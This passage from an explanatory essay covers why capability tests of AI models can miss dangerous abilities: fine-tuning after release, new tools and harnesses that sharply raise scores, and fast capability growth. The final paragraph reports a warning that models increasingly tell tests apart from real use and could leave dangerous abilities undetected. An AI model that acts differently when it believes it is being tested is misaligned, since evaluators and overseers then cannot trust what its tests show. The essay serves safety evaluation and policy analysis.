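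A test can miss a dangerous ability even if the ability grows smoothly with scale, because someone can add the missing part by fine-tuning the model after the developer has finished testing. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, a few hundred examples were enough. Ganguli and colleagues had warned that access to fine-tuning widens what a model can do in ways its developer may not foresee. The concern is greatest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Help Net Security quotes an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who expects open models to match Astra's abilities in this area during 2027, since they trail the best models by four to six months. Even a correct warning about a closed model may therefore leave only a few months to prepare for open models with the same abilities.

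New tools can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a task needs four independent skills, and a model is 99 percent reliable at three of them and 1 percent reliable at the fourth. It succeeds at the task about 1 percent of the time. If a tool then handles the fourth skill with 99 percent reliability, the success rate rises to about 96 percent. Testing each skill separately would show that only one was missing, but no safety margin in training compute would protect against this change.

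ARC-AGI-3 shows how large such effects can be. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation also ran it with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing long contexts, and it scored 99.9 percent. If the threshold for danger were between those scores, the same model would be classified as safe with the first harness and dangerous with the second. Testers can reduce this problem by using the best available tools and large token budgets, but they can't test with tools that don't exist yet.

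Frequent testing also works only if models show what they can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could leave dangerous abilities undetected. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve that problem. Repeating tests after release, with current tools and fine-tuned copies, would catch some of the other changes. The institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 56 percent in three months and 142 percent in six, so a six-month-old result is a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.
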